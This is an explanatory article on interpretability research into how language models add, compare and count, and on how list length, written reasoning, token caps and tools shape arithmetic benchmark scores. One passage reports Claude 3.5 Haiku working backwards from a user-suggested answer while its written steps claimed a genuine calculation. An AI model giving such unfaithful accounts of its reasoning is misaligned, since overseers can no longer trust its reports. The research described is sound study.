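A right answer gets the same mark however the model reached it, but researchers can partly observe the calculations inside the model. Most of their studies use sums of two short numbers, which the model answers without writing out any steps. When a model works through a longer sum in writing, it does a series of these short calculations.

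### How researchers trace a calculation

The models in these studies are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads copy information from one token's hidden state to another's. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's hidden state separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is its most likely next word or number.

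Researchers use activation patching to find which of a model's components matter for a question such as "226 − 68 =". They run the model on this question and on an unrelated one, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the internal values. Then they rerun the first question with one component's output replaced by its value from the second. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the answer depends on that component. In a related method, ablation, researchers switch a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many questions.

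A circuit is a small set of components that can produce the behaviour almost on its own. Finding one shows where the calculation happens but not how it works. To learn how it works, researchers study which inputs activate each component and how it affects the logits, then check their explanation with more patching and ablation.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models add, subtract, multiply and divide, using only questions that the model got right. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the right answer's logit. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the network then raise the right answer's logit. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%)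 in each of these MLP layers are needed.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even. No single rule produces 158, but many of these neurons raise its logit a little, and together they raise it above the logits of other answers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program classed a neuron as a heuristic if the questions that most activated it overlapped enough with the questions a rule should cover. It classed 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

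To test whether the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions the rule covered, and by less on other questions. The drop was partial because several other rules still supported each answer. When the researchers switched off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a question, accuracy fell much further.

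The Llama model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Questions it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was weaker. Such an error can't be traced to a particular step in the calculation, the way a forgotten carry can.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise individual sums. They acknowledge that people chose the rule categories by looking for patterns they could recognise, so the neurons may have structure that the categories don't capture.

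### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly pattern in the same kind of calculation. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined how its hidden states changed from one number to the next. Parts of the hidden state repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another part rose roughly in a straight line for numbers below 100. They describe the whole pattern, including a circle with a period of 100, as a generalised helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix.

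On a circle with period T, the number a has the position

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

which is an angle of 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. The table shows how this works for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
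| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The circles with shorter periods help the model distinguish them.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with the one the helix predicts for the right number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well at multiplying by 1.5, raising the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real hidden state, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

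Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, but they suspect it uses a trigonometric identity for the cosine of a sum.

The helix explains addition most clearly in GPT-J, which got only 80.5% of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 right. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%, but the helix explained less of its behaviour.

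### Two paths to 95

Researchers have also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using components called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then mapped how these features influence one another.

The model uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

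When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add separately. Its description of the school method is therefore poor evidence that it used that method.

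The model also uses the path for last digits outside written sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature for 6 plus 9 was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model was calculating the date, because a memorised date would not be expected to change in this way.

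### How far the accounts agree

The first two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but their findings seem to conflict, since one found a bag of heuristics and the other an algorithm. They may differ partly because they examined the models at different levels of detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to GPT-J's important neurons rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 would be most active for sums with a certain last digit, and one with a period of 100 for sums in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues would class both as heuristics. Rules that look unrelated could therefore be different ways of reading the same representation.

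Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths also fit this interpretation. The last-digit path has the same function as the circle with period 10, and the approximate path has the same function as the largest circle or the straight line.

The most direct later evidence comes from *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. It describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama3.1-8B. The module adds on each circle separately, and different groups of neurons handle different periods. The model also uses the module for questions about days and months. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February.

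Goodfire tested this by changing the module's output, and the month changed to match. This confirms that the circles can control the answer in the model where Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest. But Goodfire's researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their normal size, and they call their account incomplete. The experiment doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary arithmetic depends on the module, or whether circles can explain all the heuristics.

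These studies support inferring from a model's score that it performs the operation being tested, at least for short sums. The models combine information from both numbers and do not simply look up the pair. It is less clear how general the procedure is. In Llama3.1-8B, whole numbers above 999 take more than one token, and the running total in a long LLMThinkBench sum usually exceeds 999.

### Comparing two numbers

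The circles for 2, 5 and 10 can't show which of two numbers is greater, so comparison must depend on something that tracks size. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied comparison in 2023 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model had to complete with two more digits. The final MLPs raised the probability of endings above 32, and the circuit that included them was also active in several related tasks.

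Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* repeated the work with a newer method, similar to the one used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire chose the task because researchers already understood its circuit well. The new method recovered much of the known structure, but its results differed in some ways, so a circuit diagram depends partly on the method used to produce it. The differences may come from how the new method divides a calculation into features.

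Choosing a plausible year is also easier than comparing any two integers, because the model doesn't have to name the relation, handle negative numbers or recognise equality. Patching could show whether a model answers LLMThinkBench's comparison items mainly from the numbers' signs. Researchers would change the size of one number, but not its sign, so that the correct answer changes. If the internal signal for "greater than" stayed the same, the model would be relying on the signs.

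### Tokens and letters

How a program splits text into tokens affects what a model can easily count. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. The model receives each token as a code number with an associated list of values, and the code number doesn't show how the token is spelled. A person can count the letter r in "strawberry" by looking at the word, but a model must have learned which letters the word's tokens contain.

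Tokenization can hide digits in the same way. Llama3.1-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 999, so it reads 777 as one unit. GPT-J does this up to 361 and Pythia-6.9B up to 557, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark. Gemma-2-9B reads every digit separately. That makes counting digits easier, but the model then has to work out each digit's place value before it can add. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models that read digits separately.

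Putting spaces between letters usually gives each letter its own token, so it should help a great deal if tokens are the main obstacle to counting letters. *LLM the Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) examines this explanation and others based on the models' architecture and training data. It rejects the view that models are inherently unable to count letters, and finds that the most reliable remedy is to have a model reason before answering.

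Claude 3.5 Haiku can also take the first letters of four words and write them as a new word without help. Tracing showed that it worked out each letter separately and did not combine them internally before writing the word. Counting is harder in this respect because the model must combine what it finds into one number.

### Counting items in a list

Counting the even numbers in a list depends much less on spelling than counting the letters in a word does. Each number has its own token or tokens, and the circle with period 2 represents whether the number is even. A model could do well on either task and badly on the other, so neither test should be used as a substitute for the other.

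After the model has identified the even numbers, it still has to count them. If it answers at once, it needs to combine information from the whole list in a fixed number of layers. Attention heads take weighted averages, so one possible method is to average an "even" signal over the list. With k even numbers among n, this gives

k / n

and the model then has to multiply by n to get the count.

This method becomes less reliable as the list grows. In a list of 8, four even numbers give an average of 50% and five give 62.5%. In a list of 64, the averages for 32 and 33 even numbers are 50% and 51.6%, so a little noise can change the answer. A model that counted this way would do well on short lists but be off by one or two on long ones, which exact marking counts as wrong.

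The method would also help little with the mode task, because the model has to keep a separate count for each value and a single average over the list can't provide those counts.

### Several procedures for the same answer

The final answer doesn't show which procedure a model used, even when the model writes out its steps. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) presents a benchmark in which every problem can be solved in several valid ways. A model can sum four digits from left to right, from right to left or in pairs. It can sort five digits by bubble sort, insertion sort or merge sort. To add 348 and 274, it can start with the last digits and carry, or add the hundreds, tens and units separately and then combine 500, 110 and 12. It can also round the numbers first.

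All three ways of adding give 622, but Altabaa and Lafferty could often use a simple classifier to identify the procedure from the model's hidden states. This was easiest at the points in the reply where the procedures differ.

The researchers had first trained the models on worked examples of each procedure, in equal proportions. The result therefore shows that one model can contain several procedures for the same task and that researchers can tell them apart, but not that a model without this training has learned these particular procedures.

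The choice of sorting procedure can affect the score as lists get longer. Bubble sort may need 2,016 comparisons for 64 numbers, while merge sort needs at most 321. If a model makes each comparison correctly 99.9% of the time, it would complete 2,016 comparisons without a mistake about 13% of the time, and 321 about 73% of the time. Two models that compare numbers equally well could therefore get very different sorting scores.

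A model's written steps can help explain how it reached an answer, but they can also mislead. Tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku did calculate the square root of 0.64 as its written steps described. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. When the user suggested a final answer to that problem, the model worked backwards from it to a cosine value that would fit. Its written steps still presented this value as the result of a calculation.

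### Whether heuristics count as reasoning

"Heuristic" can mean a rule that is often wrong or a rule that is exact but covers few cases. This ambiguity weakens one argument, based on the internal studies, against treating arithmetic scores as evidence of reasoning. The argument is that models answer sums by combining heuristics, while reasoning requires a general procedure, so even a perfect score on sums shows no reasoning.

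Some of the rules inside these models appear to be exact. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. This rule covers only 2% of the possible pairs of last digits, but a complete set of such rules is the addition table that children memorise. The school method of addition also depends on that table, and it is still a general procedure.

Narrow rules can also combine to produce an exact answer. If a model computes the last digit of a sum and an estimate that is off by at most 4, only one number fits both. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of 92 for 36 + 59 is off by 3, so the last digit, 5, corrects it to 95. Wherever the estimates are within 4 of the sum, combining them with the last digit is a correct algorithm for addition.

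Outside that range, they don't. The estimate has to become more precise as the numbers grow, because an error of 4 is 4% of a sum near 100 but only 0.4% of a sum near 1,000. The school method avoids this problem because each column is as easy as the last. All three models Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers, even below 100, as you would expect if their precision was limited.

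A recognisable procedure can have gaps too. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add long numbers and found that it handled the digits in parallel, with different methods for different positions. The model did badly on one rare kind of sum. Any model that works this way could have trouble with a carry that passes through several columns, as in 445 + 555. In random sums of three-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed, the last column produces a carry 45% of the time. Each of the other columns passes a carry on when its two digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. A carry therefore starts in the last column and passes through both of the others in only about 0.45% of sums, so a model that failed on all of them could still score 99.5% on a random test.

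Arithmetic rules that carry over to other contexts and tasks are more than a list of stored answers, even if they stop working for large numbers. The addition rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku work in tables and references as well as in written sums, and their results can feed into further calculations. For (4 + 5) × 3, the model uses the same kind of addition features to get 9 as an intermediate result, then answers 27. In another experiment, researchers placed a small trained adder inside a larger untrained model. The larger model then learned addition and subtraction, using the adder's circuits extensively for both.

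Whether this counts as reasoning depends on the sense of the word. In the least demanding sense, reasoning means carrying out a procedure correctly, and combined heuristics can do that within a certain range. Working in unfamiliar contexts is some evidence of reasoning in the most demanding sense, though tests with unfamiliar symbols check this more directly. The studies of plain sums show little about choosing a method.

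### Choosing a quick method

*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice between a quick method and standard calculation. A person can multiply 98 by 14 by taking 14 × 100 and subtracting 28, but this doesn't help with 73 × 14. Zhuang and colleagues call such methods shortcuts, but "quick method" is clearer here because they are valid mathematics.

The benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice items, made from 50 templates in each of eight categories. Each template appears with numbers of four lengths, from 2 to 16 digits, and in three versions. A quick method works well in one version and helps only partly in another, and the control version is meant to have none. Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. All are small or older models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

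With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models used a quick method on 20% to 39% of the four-digit problems that allowed one. A prompt that encouraged intuition and easy calculations raised this to between 68% and 86%, so the models could use these methods but often didn't without that encouragement.

The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. The second prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 15 points on eight-digit items that have a quick method. But averaged over all lengths, its score rose by 9 points both on items with a quick method and on the controls, where quick methods shouldn't help. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning. The limit of 512 tokens per reply could also explain the gain, because long step-by-step calculations may have run out of space, and the second prompt asked for brief reasoning. Counting the unfinished replies would help separate the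 two explanations.

Zhuang and colleagues also asked five models whether a problem could be solved much faster with mental arithmetic or a clever observation. The models were right 61% to 66% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 66% by answering yes to every problem, so no model did better than always answering yes. If the problems with a quick method and the controls had been weighted equally, the models would have scored between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

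The models may have done better than these scores suggest, because some control items do have a quick method. One is 47 × 40, which is just 47 × 4 with a zero added. Another is 33 × 87, with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. The answer must end in 1, because 3 × 7 is 21, and that leaves 3,031 and 2,871. The first is too large, because even 33 × 90 is only 2,970. The answer key, however, lists this problem as one where no option can be eliminated, so the program would mark a model wrong for correctly answering that it has a quick method.

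This gap in the specification doesn't explain all the results. Zhuang and colleagues also asked each model to write 96 pairs of problems, one with a quick method and one without. Between 2% and 24% of the pairs passed all six automatic checks. The models often chose numbers that looked round but were still awkward to multiply mentally, such as 4,800 and 2,100. Many of the answers they supplied were also wrong, an arithmetic failure that doesn't depend on what counts as a quick method.

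## How list length, written-out steps and tools change what is measured

The longer a list is, the more chances a model has to make a mistake, whatever procedure it uses. A model's score therefore depends on how long the lists are, and also on whether it can write out its steps or run code.

### The simplest model of errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake spoils the answer. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

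pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete 64 steps without a mistake about 53% of the time. The table applies the formula to the four list lengths in LLMThinkBench, with one step for each number in the list.

| Accuracy per step | 8 numbers | 16 | 32 | 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% | 33% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 97% |

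On this model, an average of 97% means a tenth as many mistakes per step as an average of 76%. This difference would barely affect scores on lists of 8 items.

The formula can also be turned round to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate on each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

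An evaluator can check the formula by using scores on short lists to predict scores on long ones. A model that gets 90% of 8-step items right should get 0.9⁸, or 43%, of 64-step items right. If it does much worse, its steps become less reliable as the list grows.

Real scores might not fit pⁿ for several reasons. Some mistakes don't change the answer. Misreading a small number rarely matters when the task is to find the largest, while an error in a sum changes the total unless another error cancels it. Models also sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which raises the score above pⁿ.

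Differences in accuracy between lists have the same effect. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half the lists and is 98% accurate per step on the others, so its average accuracy per step is 99%. If each list takes 64 steps, the model would get 64% of the lists right. It would get only 53% right if it were 99% accurate per step on every list, because the mistakes would be spread across all the lists instead of concentrated in half of them.

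### Following a plan that the prompt supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan (which words to look up, and in what order) and all the knowledge the model needed, so the model only had to carry out the steps, which Sinha and colleagues call execution, as opposed to planning.

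The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their steps. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models kept this chance above 50% for more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

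However, the first turn is a poor guide to later turns because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. Sinha and colleagues also found that models did much better when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add them, than when they had to do both.

Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked whether the model correctly updated the total it had reached, even if that total was wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

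Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but still did worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not do worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or it may have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation.

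Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why flawless runs become rare. For the same reason, it has little effect on the score for a sum marked all-or-nothing, unless the model would otherwise have corrected its mistake. It matters more when a test gives partial credit, because the later mistakes it causes can also lose marks.

The experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it has the right plan. Elementary-operation tests are similar because their prompts state which operation to perform, so a score that falls as lists get longer is better evidence of unreliable execution than of poor reasoning.

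### What one mark for a sorted list hides

With all-or-nothing marking, a model that omits one number from a sorted list of 64 gets the same mark as one that can't sort. Herbold avoids this in SortBench by scoring three things separately. The sorting score covers the order of the output:

Sorting = 1 − (UP + UN) / 2

UP is the share of all pairs that are in the wrong order, and UN is the share of neighbouring pairs that are. The faithfulness score covers whether the items are the same:

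Faithfulness = 1 − (added + missing) / 2

Here the numbers of added and missing items are expressed as shares of the original list's length. A format validity score is 1 for a proper Python list and 0 for output that contains no readable list. The overall score is validity multiplied by the average of the other two scores.

The table shows what these formulas give for several replies to a list of 64 different numbers, assuming that the format is correct.

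| Reply | All-or-nothing mark | Sorting | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number missing | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| Two neighbours swapped | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Only two of the numbers, in order | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The list as it stood, in random order | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | about 0.75 |
| The whole list in descending order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Partial credit distinguishes a small mistake from a failure, but it also rewards replies that involve almost no sorting. A model could score about 0.75 by copying the list or by returning two numbers. On the advanced tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.750 overall and Llama 3.1 scored 0.645. The overall scores can't rule out that the models used either shortcut, but their separate scores do.

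Herbold's results show how much the separate scores add. The debug lists in the last column are already sorted or contain every item twice.

| Model | Basic: sorting | Basic: faithfulness | Advanced: sorting | Advanced: faithfulness | Debug: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.978 | 0.888 | 0.851 | 0.744 | 0.905 |
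| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 0.870 | 0.913 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.850 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.989 | 0.709 | 0.843 | 0.658 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-r1 (70B) | 0.823 | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

On the basic lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at sorting and was better than GPT-4o-mini at copying, but its overall score was lower (0.862 against 0.901). The difference came from formatting, mainly because the two Claude models each left off the closing bracket about 200 times. A reader who saw only the overall scores could wrongly conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at sorting than GPT-4o-mini.

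Claude 3.5 Sonnet's faithfulness was almost the same on the debug lists as on the basic ones, so it probably lost items through copying, not sorting. GPT-4o was almost perfect on the debug lists but not on the basic ones, so it seems to have lost items because of the sorting.

Performance also depended on the kind of item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably preserved integers but not decimals or words. Llama 3.1 often dropped minus signs. GPT-4o had trouble ordering negative integers, random letters, and words with the same three letters added to the front. o3-mini began to lose items in long lists of random letters or very small decimals, which take up many tokens.

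List length had the largest effect on the rankings. Herbold found no significant differences between the models on lists of up to 8 items, and o3-mini was clearly ahead of GPT-4o only at 256. The overall score also weights each list length by the number of items, so lists of 256 make up half the score and lists of up to 8 make up less than 3%.

On the advanced tasks, DeepSeek-r1's sorting score rose as the lists got longer, while its faithfulness fell sharply because the model returned sorted lists whose items no longer matched those in the question.

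### Sums with and without written steps

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. When models had to answer immediately, none of those tested managed more than six, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. When models could reason first, the count was over 100 for DeepSeek-R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

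Under the pⁿ formula, 80% success over 120 steps means about 99.8% accuracy per step, and 80% over 2,176 steps means about 99.99%. Lists of 64 are too short to show such differences clearly. On this task, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would get 99% of 64-step items right and Claude Sonnet 4 would get 97%, even though GPT-5 could handle five times as many steps.

A test that doesn't allow written steps measures something like mental arithmetic, because the model has to combine all the numbers in a fixed number of layers and can't break the work into short sums. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about how well the model adds when it can write out the steps.

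This limit may not be permanent. Sinha and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed number of layers can, in theory, add a whole list in parallel. They therefore tested models on multiplying chains of two-by-two matrices, which computer scientists generally believe can't be done this way. No model could multiply even two matrices without written steps. But multiplying two matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, so the failure could be due to the arithmetic alone and is weak evidence about long chains.

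It can be hard to keep a model from writing out steps. Sinha and colleagues told models to give only the answer and showed them examples. In LLMThinkBench, even with the tersest prompt that Srivastava and colleagues tried, Phi-4 averaged 235 tokens per reply, far more than a bare answer needs, so its score of 77% doesn't measure arithmetic without written steps.

Reasoning models are also harder to assess because their makers may hide the reasoning. LLMThinkBench includes GPT-5 models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

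| Model | Minimal effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 52% | 93% | 94% | 96% |

Raising reasoning effort from minimal to low increased GPT-5-nano's score by 41 points, but Srivastava and colleagues emphasise how little accuracy improves from low to high effort.

GPT-5's replies averaged 158 tokens at minimal effort but 19 at low effort, probably because the model moved its working into hidden reasoning, which this count leaves out. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 averages 992 tokens with almost the same accuracy, and o3 averages 857 instead of about 55. GPT-5's Overthinking Score of 0.989 may therefore depend on leaving out most of what the model wrote.

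### When long reasoning lowers the score

Phi-4 scored 78.92% on LLMThinkBench with an average of about 379 tokens per reply, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with about 6,066. Srivastava and colleagues classified about 5,000 replies from various models by hand. They found that 41% of Phi-4-reasoning's replies consisted mainly of repeated checking, while 16% mainly showed a useful breakdown of the problem.

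The problem seems to be how particular models use long reasoning, rather than written steps in general. Phi-4 also writes out steps, but fewer of them. In the smaller Phi-4-mini pair, the reasoning version scored 70% and the standard one 55%. o3 and GPT-5 both reached 97%, and although GPT-5 used more tokens than o3, it used only a sixth as many as Phi-4-reasoning.

Results on SortBench were also mixed. One reasoning model, o3-mini, came first, but another, DeepSeek-r1, came last. GPT-4o, which has no extra training in reasoning, came second. Herbold found that in its reasoning, DeepSeek-r1 sometimes compared words letter by letter until it lost track of the task, and then explained how sorting works instead of sorting. At other times it looked for an equation behind random numbers, or repeatedly copied the list, which gave it more chances to lose items.

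DeepSeek-r1's reasoning was by far the longest when its final output contained no readable list. Herbold takes this to confirm that overthinking caused the failures. However, long lists could have caused both the long reasoning and the failures. Comparing replies to lists of the same length and type would give better evidence.

### What a token cap tests

Srivastava and colleagues also ran the reasoning models with replies capped at 1,024 tokens.

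| Model | Accuracy without the cap | Accuracy with the cap | In the required format with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 87% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 84% | 30% | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.23% | 53.48% | 90% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70% | 44% | 79% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the models can't adapt their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. But the cap was a setting in the software, and the published prompts don't mention it, so the models probably couldn't plan to stay within it.

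For the Qwen3 models, the test mostly measures brevity rather than arithmetic when reply length is capped. At least half their replies under the cap had no answer in the required format, probably because the cap cut them off. The largest model scored 34 points more than the smallest without the cap, but only 3 points more with it.

Phi-4-reasoning's results are harder to interpret. Its capped replies averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all must have come close to the limit, yet 90% were in the required format. The model may often have boxed an answer early and then continued checking it. Or it may have repeated the instruction about the box, which a simple format check could count as an answer. Reading the raw replies would show which of these happened.

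Asking for brevity lowered accuracy much less than cutting replies off. The strictest of these prompts shortened Phi-4-reasoning's average reply to 2,235 tokens and lowered its accuracy by about 4 points. The comparison isn't exact, because these replies were still twice as long as the cap allowed, but it suggests that much of the reasoning was unnecessary.

A token limit makes sense when users pay per token or need a quick answer. The prompt should state the limit so that the test is fair.

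### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits were also central to a dispute over harder puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on steadily larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models solved small versions but failed once the puzzles became large enough, and the researchers interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

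Opus and Lawsen replied that the tests were at fault. According to the BeyondBench paper by Srivastava and colleagues, Opus and Lawsen attributed many of the apparent failures to ambiguous instructions, limited context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), or solutions longer than the model could write. They also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

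The point about length can be checked with the Tower of Hanoi, where the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per move. The last column of the table gives the result of the pⁿ formula for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 372 | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 756 | 94% |
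| 8 | 255 | 3,060 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 | 2% |

A model with a limit of 32,000 tokens can't write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks, so failing to do so shows nothing about its reasoning. Even with enough tokens, a model that knew the rule perfectly would usually make a mistake at some step.

Neither explanation accounts well for the six-disk Tower of Hanoi, which most open models failed completely in BeyondBench. The list of moves takes only 756 tokens, which fits within a model's output limit, and BeyondBench shrinks problems that would exceed that limit. A model could still use up the limit on reasoning before it writes the solution.

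Sinha and colleagues think the failures come from execution. They argue that the models know the correct plan, because the models follow it for many steps before going wrong. Their experiment with running totals shows that execution failures happen, but its prompt supplied every step of the plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to work out each move from a rule, so it might start correctly without having a rule that works throughout.

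Some of the original failures are therefore uninformative, but the dispute does not explain all the others. A more direct test would give the model correct positions from different points in a long solution and ask for the next move each time. If the model were almost always right, that would show it can apply the rule, and that it fails the full puzzle because it makes mistakes in carrying out a long sequence. If it often chose a wrong move even from a correct position, such mistakes would not be enough to explain its failures.

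### What changes when a model can run code

A model that can run code can sum 64 numbers with a one-line program. The computer does the additions, while the model has to choose the operation, copy the numbers accurately into the program and report the result. The test then mainly measures how well the model translates a request into a program.

The LLMThinkBench paper reports results on basic tasks with and without a calculator, a Python interpreter and a tool for running code.

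| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| o3 | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8% | 89.7% |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 74.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 4 points lower than Phi-4 without tools but almost 7 points higher with them. Phi-4 is apparently better at calculating and Llama better at using the tools, so neither ranking can replace the other. With tools, Phi-4-reasoning gained only 2 points, and its average reply grew from 6,066 tokens to 8,234.

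Srivastava and colleagues examined failed replies and found unfinished expressions, programs that sorted in the wrong direction, and a model that tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with a calculator. Most failures in small models were syntax errors.

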